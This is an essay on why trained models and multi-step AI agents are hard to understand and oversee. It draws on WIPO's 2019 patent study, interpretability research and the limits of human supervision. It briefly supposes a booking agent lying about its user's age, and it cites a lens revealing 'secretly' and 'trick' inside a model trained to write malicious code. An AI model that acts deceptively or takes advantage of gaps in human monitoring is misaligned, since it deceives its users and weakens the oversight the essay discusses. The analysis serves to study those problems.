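# Why increasingly autonomous AI is hard to understand, and how that feeds public fear

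## The fear described by WIPO in 2019, and the terms needed to examine it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a broad name for computer systems that do tasks that once needed a person, such as reading handwriting, driving a car or answering questions in ordinary language. Engineers build most current systems by training them on large numbers of examples instead of writing out the rules. More and more of these systems carry out long tasks with nobody approving each step. It is often hard to say why such a system did what it did. Many people are also afraid of AI, and it is natural to suppose the two are connected.

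At the start of 2019, the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and copyright, published a version of that supposition. In the introduction to a long study of AI patents, WIPO (2019) described AI as a challenging subject for many people. It said that definitions vary, the technology is complex, and AI raises difficult questions about "privacy, trust and autonomy", and that "this has led to fears about humans themselves being under threat". WIPO gave no evidence that these difficulties caused the fears, but that causal claim can be checked.

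### A study of patents

WIPO studied inventions, not the public. Its researchers searched patent databases and found 339,828 AI "patent families" (a family is the set of applications that cover one invention in different countries). They also drew on more than 1.6 million scientific papers, and on records of lawsuits and company takeovers. WIPO included comments from 27 experts, among them computer scientists, investors, lawyers and officials. *WIPO Sheds Light On Artificial Intelligence Patenting Trends In New Report* (Saez, 2019) reports that Francis Gurry, who headed WIPO at the time, told the press briefing that patents were imperfect indicators but among the best available. Inventors leave much research unpatented, and patent offices normally publish an application only 18 months after filing, so WIPO's growth rates for filings stop in 2016.

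The counts do show that AI invention has grown quickly. AI research began in the 1950s, yet more than half of the inventions WIPO found had appeared since 2013. According to the executive summary (WIPO, 2019), filings across all technologies grew by 10 percent a year between 2013 and 2016. Filings grew by 28 percent a year in machine learning, which trains a system on data, 55 percent in robotics, and 175 percent in deep learning, which stacks many layers of calculation. Deep learning filings started from a low base, rising about twentyfold from 118 in 2013 to 2,399 in 2016. Over roughly the same years, the ratio of scientific papers to inventions fell from 8:1 to 3:1, which WIPO took as a sign that AI was moving out of the laboratory and into products.

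These figures measure how active inventors were, and are a poor guide to how capable the systems had become or how many people had encountered one. Still, they make it plausible that a layperson in 2019 faced a technology that was changing faster than most. Deep learning, the fastest-growing part, is also among the parts whose internal workings are hardest to understand.

For its counts, WIPO defined AI systems as machines that get better at a task people normally do, "with limited or no human intervention". The phrase describes how a machine improves and implies little about how freely it acts. A spam filter that adjusts itself overnight fits the definition, though it only sorts mail. WIPO also covered only "narrow AI", meaning systems that do individual tasks. It set aside artificial general intelligence, which would handle any intellectual task a human brain can, and superintelligence,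 which would far surpass the brain, because neither was possible with the technology of the day. The fear in the introduction, of "humans themselves being under threat", therefore sounds more like a fear of the machines WIPO left out than of the ones it counted.

### What WIPO's contributors thought lay behind the worry

In his preface, Gurry wrote of "misconceptions and misgivings" about the nature of AI and the challenge it poses to humankind. He described these concerns as widely held and hoped that evidence would move the debate away from speculation. This implies that people fear AI partly because they misunderstand it, and that correcting the misunderstanding would reduce their fear.

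Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and the author of *AI Superpowers*, however, described AI as a bunch of numbers, "undecipherable, multiplied together in ways inexplicable to humans". He was talking about hacking, and asked how anyone would know if an intruder changed a thousand of those numbers, and what the change would do. He made no claim about public opinion. But if he is right that the numbers are inexplicable to humans in general, the worry that nobody knows what goes on inside these machines is not a misconception, and more facts might well confirm it.

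WIPO's chapter on policy gives another explanation, linking many of the concerns to a lack of specific regulation and to uncertainty about what a future with AI will look like. Neither has much to do with how a machine works internally. For example, a person could understand a credit-scoring system perfectly and still worry that no law governs its use.

WIPO also printed four short views on superintelligence:

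- Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, defined it as a system that greatly outperforms the best human minds in virtually every domain. He thought it would be the most important invention ever, and called for great care for that reason.
- Martin Ford, who writes about automation, took the threat seriously but did not think it immediate. He was afraid that it would distract people from unemployment, inequality and surveillance.
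- Frank Chen, of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, doubted the premise. Intelligence is not one quantity, he argued, and software has no built-in desires.
- Kay Firth-Butterfield, head of AI at the World Economic Forum, approved of work on controlling such systems, and wanted people to be concerned as well about bias, privacy, accountability and transparency in the narrow AI that already helps to decide on loans and prison sentences.

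None of the four attributes the danger to a failure to understand the machine. Bostrom worries about how much a superintelligence could do, and Chen offers the reassurance that it would not want anything. Firth-Butterfield comes closest when she raises transparency, but she treats it as a problem of ordinary software.

It is also awkward for the misconception theory that some of the gloomiest remarks in the study come from people who know the subject well. Boi Faltings, a professor of AI at the Swiss university EPFL, said that he was not optimistic and expected large corporations to use AI to "control and manipulate society". Twenty-seven invited contributors are no basis for a general rule about knowledge and fear. They are enough to show that knowledge does not always remove the worry. (Nor does worry mean rejection: by WIPO's account Bostrom and Ford both expected the benefits of AI to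 outweigh the harm.)

WIPO and its contributors proposed remedies that follow from these different diagnoses, though nobody spelled out the connection. Gurry wanted facts. On its web page for the study, WIPO also calls a common understanding of AI based on facts critical to getting the most out of the technology, and it introduced a pre-launch interview with Gurry by stressing that policy needs a strong factual foundation. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who wrote the foreword, wanted governments to invest heavily in education and recommended online courses as well as degrees, mainly so that more people could work with AI and share in its profits. Chen suggested that applications should explain why a machine makes a particular recommendation, and WIPO listed transparency about how systems reach their conclusions among the answers to ethical concerns. All of this may be good advice, but WIPO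 offered no evidence that any of it makes people less afraid.

### Weak points in the sentence

WIPO cited no opinion data for the fear, which is the most obvious gap in its evidence. Patents, papers, lawsuits and takeovers don't measure what the public thinks. The introduction contains no figure for how many people are afraid, in which countries, or of what, although pollsters were already asking such questions by 2019. The sentence is best read as an informed impression.

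A subtler problem is that "autonomy" can refer to people or machines. In a list with privacy and trust, it more naturally means people's capacity to govern their own lives, which several contributors worried about. Eleonore Pauwels, of the United Nations University, warned that people may unwittingly give networks of sensors and algorithms access to their bodies and minds, and so prepare the way for social control. Elsewhere, though, WIPO applied the word to machines, as in "autonomous vehicles" or robots that act with "a certain level of autonomy".

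The two readings lead to different fears. Someone who values self-government may fear a company or state that uses AI to steer people, and a completely transparent system could provoke that fear just as easily. If the worry is about the machine's autonomy, people fear a thing that acts by itself, and it matters a good deal whether anyone can follow what it is doing. The fears can overlap, since a machine that makes more decisions may leave fewer to people, but a survey question about one does not measure the other.

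Taken literally, WIPO's sentence is about difficult questions. Whether a hospital may share its patients' records with a software company is a hard question even if everyone involved understands the software. The claim that machines frighten people because people cannot understand them is stronger, and goes beyond what WIPO wrote. Lee's remark makes this claim tempting, and it has the most interesting consequences, but it needs its own evidence.

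### Models, agents and autonomy

One of WIPO's case studies illustrates training. In it, Rosalind Picard of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described a wristwatch that detects dangerous epileptic seizures. The developers collected recordings from people wearing sensors, and an expert neurologist labelled each stretch. A training procedure then found a mathematical function that turns the wrist data into the labels the neurologist would probably have given, without anyone writing a rule for what a seizure looks like at the wrist. Every watch runs that function continuously.

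The function is a small example of an AI model, which is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers adjusted by training rather than on rules that someone wrote. Training adjusts those numbers, usually until the model's outputs match a set of examples or earn a high score. In an expert system, an older kind of AI, specialists write down their knowledge as a list of simple logical tests. Anyone with patience can read such a list and see which test produced which answer, but a person can print out every number in a large trained model and still not understand how it produced an answer.

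An AI agent is a model that has tools and a goal and carries out many steps without a person approving each one. An agent asked to book a journey might search for trains, compare prices, fill in a form, run into an error and try another site, without anyone having planned that sequence. When the seizure watch detects a seizure, connected software calls and texts the wearer's caregivers without anyone's approval, but the watch is not an agent because this is a fixed response to a single event.

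A system's autonomy is how much it chooses and carries out actions without human direction. The watch has a little autonomy and the booking agent has more. Loss of control is the extreme case, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system. A system can be highly autonomous without loss of control, provided someone can still step in.

### Understanding and opacity

Understanding a system means being able to explain what it did, predict what it will do, or change it on purpose. People often have one of these abilities without the others. A nurse who has seen the seizure watch go off many times may predict quite well when it will go off again without knowing how it works. An engineer may be able to make it less sensitive by training it on new recordings, but not be able to explain a particular false alarm.

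Companies already work with such gaps. *WIPO Event* (Saez, 2019) reports that, at the launch of WIPO's study, Norbert Lütke-Entrup of the engineering company Siemens described wind farms in which the turbines, the wind and the weather affect one another in ways that even the best engineers cannot really understand. Algorithms can nevertheless raise the efficiency of such a farm by 3 percent. Engineers can therefore control the farm without being able to explain much of its behaviour, and nobody at the launch seems to have found this alarming. The statement that people "do not understand" AI is thus too vague to test unless one specifies who lacks which ability.

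Opacity is the condition of a system whose route from input to output people cannot follow. Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, distinguished three sources of it in a 2016 paper, *How the Machine "Thinks"*:

- Secrecy. A company or a state keeps the workings to itself, to protect its business or to stop people from gaming the system.
- Lack of technical skill. The code may be open to everyone, but reading code is a specialist's trade.
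- Mismatch of scale. A trained model combines a very large number of quantities at once in whatever way best fits the data, and human beings do not reason like that. A specialist with full access to the model has this problem too.

Burrell's distinction is useful because fixing one source of opacity can leave the others in place. Disclosure ends secrecy, and courses like those Ng recommended help people who lack the skill, but neither does much about a mismatch of scale, the problem Lee described.

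An exchange at the launch shows how easily people talk past each other about disclosure and understanding. A patent analyst from Nestlé complained from the audience that applicants disclose too little about their AI models. Lütke-Entrup, whose own employer has trade secrets to protect, answered that making entire models public would not help very much and would hinder innovation, since companies need some trade secrets. He agreed, however, that algorithms need to become explainable. Applicants may well disclose too little, and it may also be true, as Lütke-Entrup in effect replied, that disclosure would not produce understanding.

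### From difficulty to fear

The word "fear" in WIPO's claim also covers more than one thing. Perceived threat is a person's judgement that AI may harm them, other people or something they value. Many people calmly judge AI to be dangerous without feeling afraid. A poll that asks about risks measures this judgement, so it would be a mistake to report the result as the share of the population that is frightened.

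Using these terms, we can state the five claims that must all be true if the public fears AI because it is hard to understand. Evidence for one claim does not establish the next.

1. The systems are hard to understand for the people who build them, and not just for everybody else. If secrecy and lack of skill were the whole trouble, disclosure and teaching would deal with it, and Gurry's hope that facts would settle the debate would look much stronger.

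2. Autonomy and rapid change make the difficulty worse. It is not obvious that they must, because a system that acts over many steps also leaves a longer trail for people to inspect. On rapid change, Gurry mentioned in the interview that WIPO published before the launch that some algorithms change so constantly that an invention is no longer the same a year after the patent application. For him this was a puzzle about property rights. For anyone who studies the behaviour of a system it means that hard-won knowledge goes out of date.

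3. The public knows about the difficulty, or at least senses it. Hardly anyone looks inside a model. People would have to pick up the idea from a product that baffles them, from the news, or from experts who say in public that they do not understand their own systems.

4. Awareness of the difficulty makes people see a threat. This is probably the weakest link on its face. Most passengers cannot explain how an aircraft stays up and most patients cannot explain an anaesthetic, yet they accept both. Something has to turn not knowing into alarm, perhaps the impression that the machine acts on its own account, or the suspicion that the experts are in the dark as well. A survey cannot settle the matter by finding that the people who are most confused about AI are also the most afraid of it. Confusion may have caused the fear, but fear may also have put them off learning more, or distrust of technology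 companies may have produced both. Experiments that vary one thing at a time are better evidence.

5. The difficulty accounts for a good part of the fear, alongside lost jobs, surveillance, missing laws and the power of large companies, all of which WIPO's contributors brought up. If it does, then explanations, better knowledge or a say in what the system does ought to make people noticeably less afraid.

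The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people might not understand what their machines were doing until it was too late to stop them. If he was right, a fear of that kind would be reasonable even in someone who picked it up from a film.

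## Why the inner workings of a trained model are hard to read

Wiener's warning applies to today's AI only if even the people who build a model cannot understand how it works. Secrecy and lack of skill do not stop them, so the remaining obstacle is the mismatch of scale that Burrell described. This mismatch comes from how models are trained and how they store information.

### Written rules and trained numbers

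Suppose a programmer writes a spam filter that moves a message to the junk folder if it mentions a lottery and the sender is not in the address book. The programmer included each condition for a reason. If the filter moves a job offer from the national lottery to the junk folder, the programmer can find the line responsible and change it.

A neural network that does the same job has no such line. It consists of layers of units, which researchers also call neurons. Each unit takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes on the sum, usually after a simple adjustment such as replacing a negative value with zero. The number it passes on is its activation. To train a network, as Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, explain, engineers fix this layout and then optimise the calculations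 in it to fit a set of examples. The usual procedure is repetitive:

1. The weights start out as random numbers, and the network's first answers are worthless.
2. The training program feeds in an example, say a message that a person has marked as spam, and measures how far the network's answer is from the right one.
3. For every weight, the program works out whether a slightly larger or a slightly smaller value would have reduced the error.
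4. It moves all the weights a little in the helpful direction and takes the next example, over and over, until the errors stop shrinking.

Nobody decides during training what a particular weight is for. In a network with just two weights, where both inputs are always 2 and the right answer is always 6, any two weights that add up to 3 give a perfect answer. If the weights start at 0 and 1, training raises both equally and ends at 1 and 2. If they start at 4 and −3, it ends at 5 and −2. The only explanation for the second weight being −2 is where it started and how the errors pushed it. A large language model, a network trained to continue text, has billions of weights that were set this way.

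Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, compare training with evolution. People design the training algorithms, which are simple, but the mechanisms that come out are intricate, as they are in living things. Lindsey and most of the others work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and they write that the mechanisms behind the abilities of such models are for the most part unknown. (Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, has made the same admission to the general public in an essay.)

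### More concepts than units

A network might still be easy to read if each unit stood for one thing. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, many units in the early layers do respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve. But Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) report in *Toy Models of Superposition* that such units seem to be rare in large language models, where a typical unit responds to a mix of unrelated things.

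Their explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has units. On this account, a concept (researchers say "feature") corresponds to a direction, meaning a pattern of activation across many units. With only two units, the activations mark a point on a flat sheet, and each concept is an arrow on that sheet. Two concepts whose arrows are at right angles do not interfere with each other. A third arrow cannot be at right angles to both, so its concept interferes with at least one of the others.

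Elhage and colleagues tested the idea on tiny networks. Each network had to compress five made-up features into two units and then reconstruct them. When the features were present in nearly every example, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Networks without the step that turns negative values into zero never stored more features than they had units.

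A trained network may store several features in one unit because the benefit of storing another feature can outweigh the interference it causes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, works through the smallest case, in which two features share a single unit. One feature makes the unit positive and the other makes it negative, so the network goes wrong only when both are present and cancel out. If each is present one time in a hundred, independently of the other, that happens once in ten thousand examples. The expected error, added up over both features, is then 0.0002, compared with 0.01 for a unit that keeps one feature and ignores the other. Training that only reduces error will therefore tend to find the shared arrangement, whether or not anyone intended it.

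### Three colours in two dimensions

Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate superposition with an example in which two units have to store amounts of red, green and blue. Each colour gets an arrow of length 1, and the arrows point 120 degrees apart: red is (1, 0), green is (−1/2, √3/2) and blue is (−1/2, −√3/2). To store a mixture, the network multiplies each arrow by the amount of its colour and adds the results. To read a colour back, it multiplies each coordinate of the stored sum by the matching coordinate of that colour's arrow and adds the two products. This calculation gives 1 for an arrow with itself and −0.5 for an arrow with either of the others, and these two values determine what the network reads back from any mixture.

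| Colours present | Stored point | Read-outs for red, green, blue | After clipping negatives to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Red and green | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Red, green and blue | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only red is present, the read-outs for green and blue are wrong, but both are negative, so clipping removes them and the recovery is exact. When red and green are both present, each lowers the other's read-out from 1 to 0.5, so the right two colours are recovered, but at half strength.

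Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that when at most two colours are present, each stored point belongs to only one mixture, so a better procedure than clipping could recover the true strengths. With three colours, different mixtures can share a point. A dark red made of one third red is stored at the same point as a salmon pink made of full red with two thirds each of green and blue. All three colours at full strength cancel out, and Shi and colleagues note that no method of reading can then distinguish them from no colour at all. Superposition therefore depends on few concepts being present at once. That is probably a fair description of language, in which most words have nothing to do with any particular concept, such as Martin Luther King.

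Someone who studies one unit at a time cannot reliably tell which colours are present. The first unit has a value of 1 for red and −0.5 for both green and blue, so a value of 0.5 could mean half-strength red, red with green, or red with blue. The second unit has a value of 0 for red, for no colour at all, and for equal amounts of green and blue. Neither unit has a meaning of its own, although the two together store the colours quite well.

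A layer of *n* units has room for only *n* directions at exact right angles. If the directions can overlap slightly, their number grows exponentially with *n*, so each extra block of units multiplies it. A layer with thousands of units could therefore, in principle, hold far more concepts than units. Recovering those concepts is harder than storing them. According to Shi and colleagues, a single fixed linear read-out, the simplest kind, needs a number of units that grows almost with the square of the number of concepts present at once. A slower procedure, which searches for a small set of concepts that would account for the activations, needs a number of units that grows roughly in proportion to the number of concepts present.

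A unit can respond to several concepts without superposition. If two concepts are represented by perpendicular arrows, each lined up with one unit, turning both arrows by 45 degrees makes both units respond to both concepts, although the arrows are still perpendicular. Random starting values can also give a unit several meanings, even in a network with room for every concept. Shi and colleagues list as an open question whether superposition is a true description of trained models or just a useful one, since nobody has yet listed a real model's recoverable features and shown that they outnumber the dimensions of a layer. Units with several meanings are hard to read whether or not superposition is the cause.

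### Pulling the mixture apart

If concepts are directions, researchers may be able to find them. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reproduce the activations of one layer of the first. It usually has far more units than the layer it copies, and training penalises it for using many of them at once. Researchers hope each unit will come to represent a single concept. They then collect the text that activates a unit most strongly and use it to label the unit, for example as "Texas". People usually mean these units when they say "learned features".

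A list of features does not show how one leads to another. To trace these links, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built a replacement model, in which learned features perform much of the original model's calculation as well as describing its activations. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, has 30 million features. For a given prompt, the researchers draw an attribution graph, a diagram showing which features are active, how strongly each affects the next and which affect the output. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. An algorithm discards the weak ones, typically leaving hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections. People then group related features by hand.

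Lindsey and colleagues applied this to a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Haiku answers "Austin", which it might have done by repeating a sentence from its training data. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce the answer. The graph also shows a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use two-step reasoning and a shortcut at the same time.

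The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku itself. The researchers tested it by altering features inside Haiku. When they suppressed the Dallas features, Haiku named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". They used the same method on rhyming couplets. When the first line of one couplet ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. They found such features in about half the poems they examined.

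Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is their own estimate of how well their tool works, and they say it is hard to quantify. The examples they published are selected successes, and even those capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Researchers can measure some of what the replacement model misses. In the small 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues used for development, the replacement predicted the same next word as the original on 50 percent of test prompts, excluding those that were easy for the original. To make the two match on a particular prompt, the researchers add correction terms that nobody can interpret. Shi and colleagues report that 39 percent of the influence in the small model's graphs ran through these terms. The graphs also show what information moved from one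 word to another, but not why the model drew on those particular earlier words. Anthropic's researchers have since developed a method that explains part of this.

The result bears directly on whether opacity is a problem for the builders too. Anthropic has every weight of its own model, a specialist team and tools made for the purpose, and with all that it could give a partial explanation of one prompt in four. (Simply asking the model is no way out, since models misdescribe even how they add two numbers.)

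### Words that a model is close to using

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more recent technique, the "Jacobian lens", which starts from the model's vocabulary. For each word, it finds the internal direction that makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later. It averages the effect over a thousand prompts, so that the direction reflects a general tendency to use the word rather than its role in one sentence. The lens can then give a ranked list of the words the model is disposed to use at any point in its computation.

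Some of these words appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted, but the lens showed "halfway" and "done". In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". For anyone worried about what a system is doing, words like these are more useful than a graph of how it finds state capitals.

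At any moment only a few of these word directions are strongly active. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the patterns that a small number of them can form together. They compare its role to that of a global workspace, which in one theory of the brain is where information becomes available for deliberate reasoning and speech. In one task, they swapped the J-space part of one concept for that of another, and the new concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59 percent of trials. Swapping the rest of the concept did this in only 5 percent. Yet the J-space part accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the variation in the concepts they examined. A small and fairly readable part of the model's activity therefore seems to matter a great deal for some tasks.

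According to a summary by Anthropic, the J-space is not involved in most of what a language model does, including fluent speech, correct grammar and the recall of simple facts. A model with its J-space suppressed still chats normally but does badly at harder reasoning. The lens can also identify only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, and it gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues describe it as approximate and incomplete.

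The work has had few independent checks. Shi and colleagues note that Anthropic published it itself and used models that outsiders cannot inspect, and they found no replications. A walk-through in Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which gives the technique some support but does not test the percentages.

### Labels that sound right

People are good at seeing patterns, which is a problem for a method that relies on labels. Shi and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on BERT, an older language model. Annotators looked at sets of sentences that scored highest on one of the model's own units and found a common pattern in 80 percent of the sets. They also found one in 82 percent of the sets that scored highest on a random direction, but in only 14 percent of the sets picked at random. A convincing label is therefore weak evidence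 that the model uses the concept.

Automatic scoring has a similar weakness. One popular test measures how well a feature's label predicts when the feature is active. In 2026 Korznikov and colleagues ran this test on a sparse autoencoder whose directions they had frozen at random values. It scored 0.87, and a fully trained one scored 0.90.

The training objective can also favour features that aren't in the data. Makelov and colleagues used artificial data with exactly two underlying features, and found that a randomly constructed set of 1,000 features did better on the usual objective than the best set of two. Shi and colleagues treat all this as evidence against particular tools and scores, not against superposition itself. At least one stricter test, based on controlling the model's behaviour through its features, does separate trained features from random ones. Still, the results are a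 good reason to put more trust in the Dallas example, where the researchers changed the features and the answer changed, than in a feature that only has a plausible name.

### Explaining one output and predicting the next

Interpretability research has made uneven progress on the three abilities that make up understanding. It has made the most progress on explanation, though its explanations cover one prompt at a time and leave large gaps.

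Some attempts to change models have also succeeded. In another experiment from the survey, Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to guess people's professions, using data in which gender and profession always went together so that it could rely on gender. A person then read the labels of the 67 features that mattered most and switched off 55 that had nothing to do with profession. On balanced data, accuracy for the group that the classifier served worst rose from 24 to 76 percent, while switching off the same number of random features did not help. The improvement was smaller in a larger model, from 18 to 50 percent, and in both cases the person knew what to look for.

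Researchers are better at describing a model's features than at using them to predict its behavior. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels. The lowest requires only that a feature's value be detectable in the activations, and the highest requires that an explanation based on features correctly predict cases that weren't used to construct it. Anthropic's interpretability team reported a modest test of prediction in May 2026. A language model was given groups of three to five features with similar descriptions and had to identify which one would steer a given prompt. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork, it scored 0.457 when given examples of text that activated the features, and 0.355 when given all the information the researchers could provide, including what each feature was connected to. The team described the problem as far from solved. The test also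 involved a known intervention on a known prompt, which is much easier than predicting what a model will do in a situation nobody has tried.

Superposition helps explain why good graphs of single prompts do not add up to a general account of the model. When directions overlap, the connection between two features partly reflects how they work together and is partly an accident of the overlap. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call the accidental part "interference weights". Most features are inactive on any one prompt, so their accidental connections drop out of its graph. A description of the whole model has to account for all of these connections, which the researchers have come to see as a central obstacle. Their evidence is preliminary and comes from toy models.

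### Whether a full account is possible, or needed

Some researchers doubt that anyone will ever have a complete account of a large model. Such an account assumes that the model has a definite set of parts, and the results so far cast doubt on that. Leask and colleagues could break many of the features from one sparse autoencoder into more basic ones, and autoencoders of different sizes produced different sets of features. There may be no single right number of features to find. Some concepts also do not fit on a single direction. In several language models, for instance, the days of the week lie around a circle.

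These findings suggest that reading a model might never be like reading a program, which has a text that can be read from start to finish. They don't prove that a full account is impossible. The tools are only a few years old, and biologists manage to study cells without an agreed list of their parts.

Others doubt that a full account of a model's inner workings is needed. A simple detector, trained on the model's activations for labelled examples, can show whether the model is processing a particular concept. In tests on 500 concepts, Wu and colleagues found that such detectors did better than features from sparse autoencoders. The best way to change what the model wrote was to ask for the change in the prompt. On a scale from 0 to 2, prompting scored 0.894 and autoencoder features 0.165. Later researchers narrowed the gap by choosing the features more carefully, but prompting stayed ahead.

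The comparisons that favour simple detectors over learned features are a strong argument for using detectors when people know what they are looking for. To build a detector for deception, for example, somebody must first think of deception and gather honest and dishonest examples. Learned features can turn up concepts that nobody had listed, which is the main reason to keep working on them. The comparisons did not measure how useful this is.

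## Why independent action over many steps is harder to follow

Interpretability researchers have so far explained models one prompt at a time, and only in part. An agent runs through many prompts in a loop. The model writes an action, such as a web search or a command. Software around the model carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or runs out of budget. To explain a whole run, researchers would have to explain every pass through the loop and how each led to the next.

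### From answering to acting

The user of the travel-booking agent described earlier gives it a destination and a budget, but doesn't tell it which sites to search, whether she minds changing trains, or what to do if a site crashes during payment. The agent decides all of that along the way. If it has five reasonable options at each step, it can complete ten steps in 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, different ways.

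The agent's actions also change what it sees. Once it puts a ticket in the basket, the site may hold that seat, raise the price of the next one and log the agent out after ten minutes. By step 30, the model is reading a page that exists only because of steps 1 to 29. A tester can collect typical questions for a chatbot beforehand, but to test how an agent responds to that page, they would have to anticipate both the page and the steps that lead to it.

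People usually see an agent's results late. Someone who asks a chatbot about trains reads the answer before acting on it, but someone who has an agent book the trip may see only the finished itinerary, after the agent has bought a non-refundable ticket. If the agent misread the date at step 4, when the mistake could still have been corrected for free, every later step used the wrong date.

An agent's actions are even harder to follow when they depend on what other agents do. Two booking agents might each hold a few seats while they compare prices. Each then finds the train nearly full and buys quickly at a higher fare. Neither user could find the reason in her own agent's log, because part of the explanation is in the other agent's log.

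### How small surprises add up

Suppose an observer can correctly predict each of an agent's steps with probability 0.99, and that a wrong prediction at one step does not change the chance of a wrong prediction at another. The observer then predicts two steps in a row with probability 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98, and *n* steps in a row with probability 0.99ⁿ. The table gives the probability of predicting a whole run for this observer and for two better ones.

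| Chance of foreseeing one step | Whole run of 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

At 1,000 steps, the first observer foresees about one run in 23,000. An observer who is surprised a tenth as often can follow runs ten times as long, and no longer. So if tasks become ten times longer, people have to become ten times better at predicting single steps just to stay where they were. (The time horizon of leading models has in fact been growing quickly.)

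The table's results depend heavily on the assumption that surprises are independent. If they all fell in the same runs instead, 99 runs in 100 would go exactly as expected and the other would be surprising from start to finish. The observer would still foresee 99 percent of steps, but would also foresee 99 percent of runs, however long they were. Real agents presumably fall between these extremes. An agent that leaves the expected path reads unfamiliar material from then on, which makes further surprises likely. More runs would then be fully predictable than the table suggests, but the others would stray far from the expected path.

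### When the outcome is predictable anyway

Foreseeing every step is also a very demanding standard, and a good objection to it is that people can predict a result without predicting the steps. Someone watching a strong chess program play a beginner can't predict its moves, or she would play as well as it does, but she can safely bet that it will win. Since most people care about the result and not the moves, an agent that always gets them a good ticket is predictable in the way that matters to them.

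This is right for chess, because the observer knows the program's goal, and winning is all that anyone wants from it. A long record of games also shows that the program is much stronger than its opponent. The rules limit what can happen on the way to the win, so the program may sacrifice its queen in a way nobody understands, but it can only make legal moves. The wind farms that Siemens described in 2019 are similar, since the worst an algorithm can do there is turn some blades the wrong way, and the engineers can measure whether output went up.

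The more freedom an agent has, the less of this applies. The user who wants a cheap ticket also wants the agent not to lie about her age to get a discount, though she never thought to mention it. She could correctly predict that the agent will get the ticket and still not know whether it will lie. The objection therefore holds where people can state what they want, check that they got it, and rule out serious harm along the way, as they probably can in much office work. It fails where the method matters as much as the result and the agent has access to things its user would never have thought of.

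### Opacity combined with autonomy

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) argues that opacity and autonomy together are worse than opacity alone. Its example is a system that security services use to spot threats, which flags an unarmed person for reasons nobody could have predicted. If the system only makes recommendations, a human looks at the video, sees that there is no weapon, and the error goes no further. If the same system is inside a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself, the same error may kill someone. The operators could not have set limits to prevent it, because they did not know which mistakes the system was prone to, and they can't stop it if the weapon is out of radio range.

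The machine is equally opaque in both versions, but autonomy removes the pause in which a person could make up for not understanding it. I think this is the main reason opacity matters more in an agent than in a chatbot, and it applies outside the military too.

An obvious remedy is to restore the pause by having a person approve each step (a human "in the loop") or watch the system and step in when necessary ("on the loop"). Wood and Rebera doubt that either arrangement guarantees control. The supervisor may not understand the system well enough to notice a problem, may be unable to monitor every relevant step, or may trust the machine too much. In high-frequency trading, no human is fast enough to intervene. Wood and Rebera propose relying on the trained judgement of the people who decide when and where to use such systems, and they describe judgement as a finite resource. The proposal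 seems sensible, but it makes limited attention a serious problem.

### The supervisor's job

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described this problem in 1983 in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate what they can, often because they regard the operator as unreliable. They then leave the operator to do two things people are bad at, watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

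Bainbridge noted that even a well-motivated person cannot keep up effective attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Taking over from an automatic system is difficult because skills fade without practice and because the operator has lost track of the process. Operators of manually controlled plants used to come in before their shifts to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but someone who has to take over in an emergency cannot do this. When a computer does a job because it can weigh more factors, and faster, than a person can, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them, and can at most judge whether the results look acceptable.

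Bainbridge's operators at least had one plant each, with dials that showed its normal range. Anthropic has given a figure of about 30,000 agents running at once. Assume that each takes one action a minute, all day:

- 30,000 agents × 60 minutes × 24 hours = 43.2 million actions a day.
- A reviewer who reads one action every ten seconds, for eight hours without a break, gets through 2,880.
- 43.2 million ÷ 2,880 = 15,000 reviewers, or one for every two agents.

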